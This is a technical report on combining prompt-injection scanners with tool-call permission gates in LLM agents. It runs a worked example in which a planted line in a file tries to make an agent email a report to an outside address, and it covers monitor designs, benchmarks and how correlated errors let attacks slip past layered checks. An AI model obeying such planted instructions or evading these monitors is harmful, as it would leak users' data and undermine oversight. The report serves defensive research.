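# Using prompt-injection scanners to inform tool-call authorization in LLM agents

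## Prompt injection, scanners and permission checks

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), in which someone places instructions in text the model will read and the model follows them. The attack is indirect when the attacker has no access to the application and plants the instructions in content the application will later fetch, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Prompt injection is most dangerous in LLM agents because they act on what they read. For example, an attacker could make an agent send messages if it has an email tool, or move money if it has a payment tool.

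Developers commonly put two checks around such an agent. A scanner checks incoming text for planted instructions. A gate examines each action that the agent proposes and allows it, stops it or sends it for review. The two can run independently, or the developer can let the scanner's result influence the gate's decision. Researchers have begun to measure how useful that link is.

### The agent loop

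In an example from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent works through the request in a loop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of the field by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), describes the loop's parts.

1. The host, an ordinary program that runs the model, gives it the user's request and the definitions of the available tools, say a file search and an email function.
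2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a function with particular arguments. Here it searches the files for "quarterly report".
3. The host runs the function. Whatever comes back, such as a file identifier and the text of the file, is the tool output.
4. The host adds the tool output to the text that the model has already seen. Working from this longer text, the model writes the next call, which emails the file to Alice.
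5. The cycle repeats until the model replies to the user instead of calling a tool.

The search changes nothing outside the agent. The email discloses information, so sending it is a side-effecting call, as is making a payment, deleting a file or changing a permission.

Suppose someone has added a line to the report asking that a copy also go to an outside address. The agent receives this line at step 3, in the same tool output as the identifier and contents it needs for its task. The agent may then write to Alice, to the outside address, or to both.

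### Why position does not settle the matter

The host joins the user's request, the tool definitions and every tool output into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that an LLM processes). Markers show where the text from each source begins, but nothing in the model's design forces it to use them, so it may not treat everything from step 3 as data.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the contents of the field as a command. An LLM has no equivalent safeguard, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C thinks it quite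 possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally distinguish text from different roles. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained small classifiers to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. When they applied the classifiers to text whose style and marker disagreed, the results followed the style. Text that sounded like a user registered internally as user text even when its marker labelled it a tool output. Newer models ignore most plain injections, but Ye and colleagues attribute this to memorised attack patterns and doubt that the models reliably track which role a passage comes from.

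The position of injected instructions in a document affects how well an attack works, but it does not protect the agent. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, inserted attack instructions at the start, middle and end of documents and found that those at the end worked best on four models of that period. Liu (2026) writes in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that an agent "cannot tell instructions from data by position alone".

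### Two different questions

A scanner estimates whether a text, such as a file, contains an injection, while a permission check determines whether the user authorized a specific tool call, such as sending that file to a particular address.

A gate cannot simply refuse every call that depends on a tool output. The user never gave the file's identifier and probably does not know it, so the agent has to take it from the search result. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* therefore distinguishes runtime instantiation, in which a tool output fills in a detail of something the user has already authorized, from authority expansion, in which it adds an operation, a recipient or an effect that the user never authorized. The search result here does both, since it supplies the file identifier (instantiation) and the outside address (expansion).

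In the paper's notation, a call *c* at step *t* consists of a tool and its arguments, *U* is the user's request, and a violation occurs when

Violation(*t*) = Execute(*c*) ∧ ¬Permitted(*c* | *U*, earlier legitimate steps).

In words, a call ran without permission from the request and the legitimate work done so far. This definition doesn't depend on whether any text was malicious, so there are four possible situations, depending on whether malicious text was present and whether such a call ran.

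| | The user authorized the call | The user did not authorize the call |
|---|---|---|
| **The file contains the planted line** | The agent ignores the line and emails only Alice | The agent emails the outside address |
| **The file is clean** | The agent emails Alice | The agent emails the whole finance department |

In the top left cell, the scanner's alert is correct, but blocking the email to Alice would still be a mistake. When testing scanners, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) scores whether an injection is present separately from how the model then behaves. A model that quotes, translates or refuses the planted instruction does not count as compromised.

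In the bottom right cell, the scanner correctly raises no alert, but the call is still wrong. Agents make such mistakes even without an attacker. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) mention that an agent may issue a return before the customer has confirmed it.

An error in one check also need not cause an error in the other. If the scanner misses the planted line, a gate that compares recipients with the user's request can still block the outside address. Conversely, a gate that allows all email will let the copy out even if the scanner correctly flags the file.

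The scanner's task is also less clear-cut than it seems, because many instructions in tool outputs are legitimate. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that tells the visitor to log in first. An agent that ignores this instruction cannot finish the purchase. The paper adds that the same sentence may deserve trust in a site's official interface but not in a customer review, so wording alone does not always show whether an instruction is legitimate.

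### The confused deputy

Ordinary access control would probably let the leaked copy through, since the email would be sent from the user's own account with valid credentials. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether policy and delegation permit that action. Here the agent passes authentication but is not authorized to send this file to this recipient.

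Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority for the benefit of someone who has none. The attacker cannot send mail from the user's account, so they use the planted line to get the agent to send it. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends prioritizing deterministic limits on what the system can do over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

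Surapani and colleagues argue that the decision made at the time of a tool call should draw on records of who delegated what authority to whom and where the content behind the proposed action came from. A gate that checks only the user's request uses only the delegation record. A scanner's alert adds a rough estimate of whether the content looks like an attack, but it doesn't identify where the content came from.

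### What each check returns

Most scanners that developers can download are small classifiers that give a text a score between 0 and 1. The developer sets a threshold, often 0.5, and the scanner labels any text that scores above it "injection". This label is an alert even if the text contains no injection. In Liu's tests, for example, PIGuard, a scanner from 2025, gave the harmless confirmation "Password updated." a score of 1.00.

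A general-purpose LLM can also serve as a scanner. Liu gave a model the user's request and one tool output, asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested, and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score. With either kind of scanner, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed injections. Among the fifteen classifiers Liu tested, false-alarm rates on harmless tool outputs ranged from zero to over 90 percent. The developer also chooses how the system responds to an alert, from deleting the text to checking later calls more closely.

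A gate returns a decision about a call: allow, review or block. Review usually means that the user or a slower checker looks at the call before it runs. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, express the choice as a ratio,

safety margin = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its intention) / risk of the action.

The system runs the call above an upper threshold, asks the user to confirm it between the upper and lower thresholds, and refuses it below the lower one. This is more a conceptual framework than a procedure, because the trust terms still need numerical values, and a scanner's score is one possible source of them.

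Other gates check the parts of a call against the scope of the task. *AgentTracer* (2026) first derives that scope, and the supporting operations the task needs, from the user's request. It then checks, among other things, whether the call's operation and target fall within the scope. A single explicit violation marks the call as misaligned. Authorization for an item does not extend to whatever that item mentions, so permission to read the report would not cover an address written inside it.

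A gate can still make mistakes. When a user writes "Send it to Alice" in ordinary language, some component has to work out which Alice they meant and whether sharing a link counts as sending. Wrong answers lead to false alarms and misses of the gate's own.

### Measures of success and failure

The counts below come from a hypothetical example in which a scanner reads 1,000 tool outputs, and an agent attempts 100 tasks without an attack and 200 with an attack.

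| Measure | What it counts | Invented count | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Injected items among everything the scanner reads | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | Injected items that the scanner flags | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Harmless items that the scanner flags | 20 of 990 | about 2% |
| Benign utility | User tasks completed with no attack present | 70 of 100 | 70% |
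| Utility under attack | User tasks completed with an attack present | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal | 30 of 200 | 15% |

TPR and FPR also apply to a gate, where TPR is the share of dangerous calls it stops and FPR is the share of harmless calls it stops. Liu compares scanners by their TPR at the threshold that yields an FPR of 1 percent, because a deployed scanner processes far more harmless text than injected text.

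An injection that the scanner misses can still fail, because the agent may ignore it or the gate may block the resulting call. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* counts an attack as successful only if an unauthorized call takes real effect, so a malicious plan or a rejected call alone does not raise the attack success rate.

Definitions of utility under attack differ. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, count a case as a success only if the agent completes the user's task without any adversarial side effects. The formula in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* requires only that the user's task succeed. If both Alice and the outsider receive the report, the case fails under the *AgentDojo* definition but passes under a literal reading of the formula.

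All the attack figures also depend on the attacker. A defence can do much worse against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence, than against a fixed list of attack texts. Liu used fixed attacks, so treats the detection rates as upper bounds.

### Four benchmarks

Most published measurements come from a few shared test sets. One of these, AgentDojo, simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging. Its first version paired 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a later total of over 900. Fixed code checks the final state of the simulated environment, such as whether money was transferred, because an LLM grader might fall for the same injection as the agent.

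AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 injection cases in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party and to replan. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning.

τ-bench simulates retail and airline customer service, with an LLM in the role of the customer, and compares the final database with the correct one. It contains no injections, so Liu added some by writing attack text into product names.

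BIPIA, a benchmark by Yi and colleagues, consists of questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, plus a summarization task, with attack text inserted into the material. It tests only what a model writes and involves no tool calls, so it can be used to test whether a scanner detects an injection, but not whether a permission check would have blocked a resulting tool call.

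## Ways a scanner's alert can change a later tool-call decision

A developer who runs both a scanner and a gate has to decide what an alert should change. Suppose the scanner flags the quarterly report because of the planted line, and the agent then tries to email both Alice and the outside address. Ideally, the alert would help stop the outside email without affecting the one to Alice. It should also do little harm when the scanner flags a clean report by mistake.

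Developers and researchers have tried six broad designs. Each of the first five ties the alert more closely to the tool-call decision than the one before. The sixth reverses the order, so a risky call triggers the scan.

### Removing the text or stopping the task

The simplest design acts on the text and does not involve the gate that authorizes tool calls. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) calls this design the tool-result boundary gate, but in this report it is a scanner with a fixed response, because it examines tool outputs and not tool calls. It works in three steps.

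1. The software intercepts a tool output before the host adds it to the model's context.
2. Several detectors, including pattern matching and trained classifiers, examine the text, and the software sorts any finding into one of a few attack families.
3. Depending on the family or the tool, the operator's policy blocks the output, passes it on with a flag attached, or quotes the suspicious text so that it reads as data.

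Munirathinam's open-source library prompt-shield includes such a component. Munirathinam counts four research systems from April to July 2026 that use the same pattern, and claims credit only for the name.

If the software blocks the report, the agent has nothing to send, so neither the outside address nor Alice gets a copy. A false alarm also keeps the report from Alice, but without preventing a leak. Munirathinam considers false alarms especially harmful here because they break tasks silently, so operators notice them less readily than missed attacks. Removing only the planted line would let the agent finish the job, but if part of the instruction remains, the gate treats the resulting email like any other because it has no record of the alert.

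A system can check both tool calls and tool outputs without using an alert on an output to inform decisions about later calls. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a guardrail for agents, uses an LLM to compare each proposed call with the user's goal before the call runs, and then does the same for the tool's output. If the user asks about the weather, the guardrail flags a call that makes a wire transfer, and it also flags a weather result that includes the user's bank balance, even though that result contains no instruction. The developer sets the confidence needed for either check to flag something, which is 0.7 in the sample configuration. The documentation describes no way for an alert on an output to make the check on the next call stricter.

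OpenAI tested the guardrail on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6 percent of the misaligned actions, while the smaller GPT-4.1 nano caught none. The default model took a median of 1.5 seconds per check. The misaligned actions included calls unrelated to the request, such as looking up bank accounts while scheduling a meeting. The outside email is probably harder to catch, because the user did ask for an email and only the recipient is wrong.

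### Passing the text on with a warning

The host can instead give the agent the whole report with a warning that it may contain an injection. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this in its auto mode. The agent then has everything it needs to write to Alice, and a false alarm does little more than make it unnecessarily cautious. But the protection depends on the same model the attacker is trying to steer. If the agent writes to the outside address anyway, the gate again decides without the alert.

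Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, compared warnings with refusals in a related setting. ClawSentry is a security monitor for coding agents, and part of it reviews skill packages, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent can install. They varied only the response to a flagged package and ran 60 test cases for each response.

| Response to a flagged package | ASR | Tasks completed |
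|---|---|---|
| Refuse the package | 8.47% | 18.64% |
| Admit it with a caution in its documentation | 24.56% | 21.05% |
| Admit it and send the agent a safety note during the task | 10.53% | 17.54% |

Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that refusal is structurally stronger, because a warning only adds advice to a context that the attacker has already shaped. After exclusions for technical failures, the percentages correspond to 5 successful attacks with refusal, 6 with the safety note and 14 with the written caution. Refusal therefore did much better than the written caution but beat the safety note by only one case. The test also involved installed packages, and a warning about one suspicious line in a report might work better or worse.

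### Applying a fixed rule

Once the alert reaches the gate, the developer can write a rule such as "after an alert, send every side-effecting call to the user for review". Under this rule, both emails wait for the user, who can approve Alice's and refuse the other. If the rule blocks both emails instead, the result for the user is much the same as losing the report. The defence in *LivePI* (2026) has a similar gate, which takes scanner results among its inputs and returns allow, review or block.

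A fixed rule is easy to inspect and doesn't depend on the agent heeding a warning, but it responds to a barely suspicious sentence the same way as to an obvious attack. The rule would add much more to a gate that normally allows all email than to one that already compares recipients with the user's request. In the second case, it would only add an extra review of the email to Alice.

### Raising a numerical risk score

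A score lets the strength of the alert and the danger of the call both count. ClawSentry rates each proposed action on six dimensions: the danger of the tool (D1), the sensitivity of its target (D2), the danger of the command (D3), recent risky behaviour in the session (D4), distrust of the agent or its workspace (D5) and evidence of injection (D6). An external document with hidden override instructions would raise D6. With the weights that Wang, Wei and colleagues list for their high-security benchmark setting, the base risk is

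B = 0.40 × max(D1, D2, D3) + 0.25 × D4 + 0.15 × D5,

and the final score is

S = B × (1 + λ × D6/3), with λ = 0.70.

Taking the maximum of the first three ratings avoids counting one danger several times under different descriptions. A score of 0.50 counts as medium risk, 1.20 as high and 1.80 as critical.

The following example uses invented ratings on an assumed scale from 0 to 3. Both calls have D4 = 0 and D5 = 1.

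| | File read | Outbound email |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of D1, D2 and D3 | 0 | 2 |
| Base risk B | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| S with no injection evidence (D6 = 0) | 0.15 (low) | 0.95 (medium) |
| S with weak evidence (D6 = 1) | 0.19 (low) | 1.17 (medium) |
| S with strong evidence (D6 = 3) | 0.26 (low) | 1.62 (high) |

The alert adds B × λ × D6/3 to an action's risk score, so the increase is proportional to the action's base risk, B. Strong evidence adds about 0.67 to the email's score but only about 0.11 to the read's. If the alert added 0.67 to every call, the read would reach 0.82 and count as medium risk. An action with a base risk of zero stays at zero whatever the scanner finds. The agent can therefore keep searching and reading after an alert without the scores for those calls rising much.

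This works only if the base risk is right. A web request that looks like a read can leak data through its URL, but an alert would barely raise its score if the developer had rated it harmless. The score also can't distinguish the two emails, because none of the six dimensions compares the recipient with the user's request. If both emails have the same ratings, an alert moves both from medium to high.

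ClawSentry leaves that distinction to later review and uses the score mainly to route calls and keep records. Fixed rules decide clear cases first. For example, they normally allow a plain read of an ordinary workspace file immediately, although injection evidence can prevent this immediate approval. An LLM then reviews uncertain calls, and a second, more thorough reviewer with read-only tools investigates the few that remain. In one set of tests, the two reviewers together handled requests equal in number to 13.8 percent of all runtime events.

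The full system reduced ASR on two benchmarks of malicious skills. On the 155 cases in SkillsSafety, ASR across five combinations of agent and model fell from a published 33.5–49.7 percent to 9.1–15.0 percent. On SkillInject, ASR for concealed attacks on GPT-5.4 in the Codex coding agent fell from 39.6 to 2.6 percent, with almost no drop in task completion. Kimi K2.5's completion rate on these tasks dropped more, from 79.2 percent without ClawSentry to 64.4 percent with it. On clean tasks with clean skills, agents still completed 98.7 percent.

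None of these results isolates the effect of the injection signal. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that removing the package review raised ASR from 12.7 to 23.7 percent, and that separately removing the system's memory of denied actions raised it to 19.3 percent. They report no test without D6 or with λ set to zero, and package review acts before any runtime score exists, so the multiplier may have contributed a lot or almost nothing.

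*FinHarness* (2026), a safety monitor for finance agents, instead takes the maximum of several risk signals. Text resembling an injection in a call's arguments scores 0.35. On its own, such text raises the risk score of a call in the lowest permission tier from 0.10 to 0.35 but leaves a call in the highest tier at 0.80. The evidence therefore has the most effect on calls that otherwise look harmless, the reverse of ClawSentry's multiplier.

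Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *STARS*, add the evidence instead:

risk = request evidence + λ × g × context evidence + bonus.

Context evidence covers untrusted tool outputs and whether their content flows into a dangerous operation. The factor g limits the influence of this evidence unless the tool fits the request, and the bonus applies when the request contains destructive language and the tool is powerful. A further step combines this risk with a rating of what the tool can do in general. On 450 test cases of indirect injection, an attack type absent from the training data, the combined score reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.439. This metric measures how well a method ranks high-risk calls above the rest, and 1 is perfect. The best method that ignored context reached 0.380. Both figures are modest, since a random ranking would score roughly the share of calls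 labeled high-risk, which was at most 36 percent.

### Placing the session under closer review

An alert can also change how the gate treats the rest of the session. Suppose the agent reads the flagged report, makes several ordinary searches and then writes the emails. A stored state keeps the alert available when the gate checks the emails. This state determines how closely the gate examines a call, but it doesn't force a block, and the outcome depends on that examination.

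*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes SARA, a system that gives side-effecting calls a full authorization review once a tool output has suggested an action. If the user asked the agent to email Alice, that email should pass the review, but one to an outside address should not, because the request doesn't support it. If the scanner flags a clean report, the agent should still complete the task after extra checks, provided the review is accurate.

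ClawSentry keeps a related kind of state, a record of denied actions. If the gate refuses the outside email and the agent then tries to upload the same file with a shell command, ClawSentry compares the two actions' effects and targets. It handles exact repeats with fixed rules and sends uncertain matches to its most thorough reviewer.

A system can keep the state for each source instead of each session. In a test of prompt-shield, Munirathinam sent ten texts from one source that each scored just below the alert threshold. The software then blocked a later text from the same source, although that text also scored below the normal threshold. This catches an attacker who probes the scanner repeatedly, but it could also penalize a busy, legitimate source whose messages often look slightly suspicious.

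### Letting a risky call trigger the scan

The remaining design starts from the proposed call. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for the text that led to the call and then judges that text. The recommended deployment has four steps.

1. The agent proposes a call on a list of high-risk actions. For a coding agent, the list might include shell commands and access to credentials, but not reading files or running tests.
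2. A small model processes the user's task, the earlier tool outputs and the proposed call. AgentWatcher uses its attention weights, which indicate how strongly the call draws on each earlier token, to select three passages of up to 210 tokens each.
3. Another LLM receives these passages, the task, the call and a set of written rules. One rule exempts harmless instructions that the task requires. The LLM explains its reasoning briefly and decides whether the passages contain an injection.
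4. If they do, the host can stop the agent and warn the user.

The list matters because each scan is slow. Wang, Zou and colleagues measured 8.2 seconds per check on one A100 graphics processor, though they describe the delay as around 10 seconds. In the quarterly-report task, checking the search, the file read and the email to Alice would take about 25 seconds, compared with about 8 for the email alone.

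With GPT-4o mini as the agent on AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22 percent to 1 percent or less, while benign utility fell only from 73 to 71 percent. The main experiments test the detector but not the proposed list of tool calls, so they don't show how many attacks would succeed through calls a developer left off the list.

AgentWatcher still checks the text, not whether the user authorized the tool call. In an example from the paper, it flags a planted instruction to transfer money, although the agent has proposed only a harmless date lookup. It could likewise stop the email to Alice if the planted line were among the selected passages.

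Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, also start from the call but try to save the task. At each step the agent predicts which tools it might plausibly use next. If it then proposes a different tool, ActGuard hides relevant passages one at a time and calculates, for each passage,

Δ = log(*P* of the proposed tool with the passage / *P* without it) − log(*P* of the expected tool with the passage / *P* without it),

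leaving aside an adjustment for the length of tool names. Suppose a planted line asks the agent to delete the report. Hiding the line lowers the probability of the delete tool from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of the email tool from 0.3 to 0.8. Using natural logarithms, Δ is about 2.8. Any value above zero sends the passage to another LLM for verification.

This comparison of tools would not catch the email to the outside address, because the agent expected to send email. ActGuard therefore also searches earlier tool outputs for a call's arguments, and it finds the outside address in the planted line. If the verifier confirms an injection, ActGuard masks that passage and the agent writes its next call from the cleaned context, which should send the email to Alice. The verifier could still miss the planted line, or wrongly flag text the task needs and cause ActGuard to mask it.

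*AttriGuard* (2026) describes a similar check that doesn't start by looking for an injection. It tests whether the user's task would still justify the call if the tool output could supply facts and arguments but no new instructions. The email to Alice passes this test, but the outside email fails.

*CheckTool*, a method in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), checks a tool output before the agent acts on it. It shows the output to an LLM and treats it as suspect if the LLM responds with a tool call. The software can then reject the output or have the LLM remove the part that prompted the call. CheckTool would probably also flag legitimate instructions, such as a checkout page's request to log in.

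### Scope, duration and evidence

Any design has to specify which tool calls an alert affects. Applying the alert to every call that draws on a flagged document may be too broad. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bill that contains both the correct account and a planted request to pay a "service fee" to a different account. The legitimate and malicious payments use the same tool and draw on the same document, so an alert on the document applies equally to both.

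SIEVE limits which calls need close review by planning from the user's request. Before the agent starts, SIEVE records the expected tools and where each argument should come from. In the quarterly-report task, the recipient should be Alice and the file identifier should come from the search. If every argument matches, the call passes without further review. A mismatch or an unclear case goes to a scored review that approves the call, asks the user or blocks it. SIEVE has no separate injection scanner, but a developer could use its matching step to keep an alert from affecting the email to Alice.

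A scanner's alert might also have little effect in the scored review. Liang and colleagues give the reliability of the source a weight of 0.1 in a score that leads to approval at 0.8 and a block at 0.5. If an alert lowered only that reliability rating, even a rating of zero would reduce the score by no more than 0.1. That could change an approval into a question to the user, but not into a block.

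How long an alert stays in effect matters because an agent can act on planted text many steps after reading it. ClawSentry counts high-risk events towards its session rating for a configurable period, which was 300 seconds in the benchmarks. The planted text may remain in the agent's context after the rating has expired. SARA avoids this gap by keeping its record until the task ends or someone resets it, but this also prolongs the effect of a false alarm. Both approaches may miss cases where an agent saves the planted text in its notes and reads it again during another task.

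An alert can also arrive too late. ClawSentry analyses tool outputs in the background while the agent continues. If the analysis finishes before the agent proposes the outside email, it can increase scrutiny of that call. Otherwise the email gets only the usual checks.

An attacker's text should not be able to clear the alert it triggers, and approval of one action should not carry over to the next. In ClawSentry, the LLM reviewer can raise a call's risk level on its own but can lower it only with a separately validated clearance for that specific event and effect. Permission to email Alice therefore wouldn't cover an email to the outside address. Some findings from fixed rules stay in force whatever the reviewer concludes.

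Finally, the developer has to decide whether the gate receives the suspicious text or only a score. A score contains no wording that could mislead an LLM inside the gate, but it doesn't show which call the alert concerns. With the text, the gate can trace the outside address to the planted line and Alice's name to the user, but it is also exposed to the attacker's words. ClawSentry limits the damage by restricting its most thorough reviewer to read-only tools, so a successful injection could still make that reviewer misjudge the call but could not make it run commands.

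## What probability theory says about combining the two checks

The scanner and the gate will both make mistakes in any design. Basic probability shows how those mistakes combine and when a gate should act on an alert. The examples below use invented numbers.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

In the simplest design, the software withholds any tool output that the scanner flags. A planted instruction then causes a harmful call only if the scanner misses it, the agent follows it and the gate allows the resulting call. The probability of all three is

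P(attack succeeds) = P(scanner misses) × P(agent follows | scanner misses) × P(gate allows | scanner misses and agent follows),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose the scanner misses 18 percent of injections, the agent follows 30 percent of those it reads, and the gate allows 5 percent of the resulting tool calls. The attack success rate is 0.18 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.0027, or 0.27 percent. Without the scanner, it would be 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5 percent. Anthropic relies on the same reasoning when it claims the layers in Claude Code's auto mode compound.

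The formula always holds when it uses the right conditional probabilities. A developer who tests the gate separately and finds that it allows 5 percent of attackers' calls can't assume it also allows 5 percent of the calls that follow a scanner miss. If it allows 20 percent of the calls that follow a miss, the attack success rate is 0.18 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 1.08 percent, which is four times the 0.27 percent calculated with the 5 percent figure.

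The gate could still allow 5 percent of calls on average in that case, as long as it allowed only about 1.7 percent of the calls caused by injections the scanner catches. The scanner would then help much less than it seems to, reducing the attack success rate only from 1.5 to 1.08 percent, because the gate would have blocked most of the injections the scanner catches anyway.

If an alert makes the gate stricter but leaves the text in place, the agent can still follow an injection that the scanner caught, which gives attacks a second way to succeed. Suppose the agent does so 30 percent of the time and the stricter gate allows 1 percent of the resulting calls. This adds 0.82 × 0.30 × 0.01, or about 0.25 percentage points, to the attack success rate.

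### When both checks miss the same attacks

The two checks' errors are probably correlated, partly because some attacks are harder to recognize than others. Suppose the planted line in the quarterly report reads "Our auditor also needs a copy of this" and gives an outside address. It contains none of the usual attack wording, so the scanner may miss it. A gate that asks an LLM whether the call looks reasonable may miss it too, because companies do send reports to auditors. The agent may also be more likely to follow such a line than a crude one, which would raise the middle factor in the formula.

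The checks can also share a weakness if they use similar models or training data, or if the gate reads the planted text. A gate that only compares recipients with the user's request is less exposed to this problem because the attacker's wording doesn't affect the comparison.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two checks that judge the same attack:

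P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With miss rates of 18 and 5 percent, a correlation of only 0.32 produces the fourfold increase above. The highest possible correlation with these rates is about 0.49, at which the scanner misses every attack that the gate misses and so prevents no additional harmful calls.

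Alotaibi and Ahmed studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model produce forbidden content, and tested seven defences on two older open models. Combining the defences' separately measured rates gave a predicted refusal rate of 60 percent on harmless prompts, but the assembled system refused 83 percent of them. The same method also underestimated how often attacks succeeded, wherever the data were precise enough to tell.

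Yang (2026) ran a more relevant test in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 560 agent actions that a gate should block. The checks were LLM judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

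The number of actions that both judges missed was thus nearly five times what it would be if their misses were independent. The number that both the rules and the judge missed was close to what independence would predict. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang estimates that shared difficulty explains 32 to 62 percent of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the method.

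Yang also found that improving one check does not always improve the system. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate by 20 percent, but the judges together already stopped every additional dangerous action those rules caught.

These results favour combining checks that work in different ways, but they don't show that rules and judges fail independently. On another team's collection of risky shell commands, the misses of rules and judges overlapped considerably more. Yang also used no adaptive attacks, and every check read the proposed action. A scanner reads the tool output instead, so its errors might overlap with the gate's more or less than the errors of Yang's checks overlapped with each other.

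### Why most alerts are false

A scanner with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if injections are rare. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains this with a medical test that is 99 percent accurate for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

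The same calculation applies to a scanner. Suppose a scanner with a TPR of 82 percent and an FPR of 1 percent reads a million tool outputs, of which 1 in 10,000 contains an injection. This TPR and FPR are about as good as those of the best scanner Liu tested on AgentDojo.

- Of the 100 injected outputs, the scanner flags 82.
- Of the 999,900 harmless outputs, it flags 9,999.
- An alert is therefore right 82 times in 10,081, or about 0.8 percent of the time.

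In general, with a base rate of π,

P(injection | alert) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

When π is small, a better TPR hardly helps. Even if a scanner caught all 100 injections, only about 1 percent of its alerts would be correct. Axelsson reached the same conclusion about computer intrusions. In his example, 20 of a million daily log records come from intrusions. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, 66 percent of alerts are correct at a perfect detection rate, and 58 percent are correct at a detection rate of 70 percent. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alerts are correct even at a perfect detection rate.

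Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect on detectors that examine the record of an agent's finished session. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranked a random attacked session above a random harmless one about 88 percent of the time. If 2 percent of sessions were attacked, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At the same attack rate, 11.7 percent of alerts would be correct if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9 percent if they were all chosen to look suspicious.

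This problem usually doesn't show up in test sets. In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the mixed test sets. The real base rate is often unknown and probably varies by source, since strangers can more easily write to a public web page than to a company's internal database.

When attacks are rare, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out, acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for responding to them. Waiting suits an agent's gate because the alert arrives when the agent reads the text, but the gate doesn't have to decide until the agent proposes a call, which provides more evidence.

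### Adding evidence from the proposed call

It is easiest to combine evidence using odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, or how much more often that evidence appears with an injection than without one:

odds after the evidence = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio of the alert × likelihood ratio of the call.

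The alert's likelihood ratio is TPR/FPR, or 0.82/0.01 = 82. Suppose the agent then proposes to email an address that appears only in the flagged text. If this happens after 10 percent of injected outputs and 0.2 percent of harmless ones, the call's likelihood ratio is 50. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds become

1/9,999 × 82 × 50 ≈ 0.41,

which is a probability of 0.41/1.41, or about 29 percent. The same call without an alert would leave the probability at about 0.09 percent, so the gate learns much more from the two signals together than from either alone.

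| Base rate | P(injection) after an alert | P(injection) after an alert and a suspicious call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.6% | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 3.9% |

An email to Alice would not raise the probability in this way. The user asked for it, so the agent would probably propose it with or without an injection, and its likelihood ratio would be about 1 or lower.

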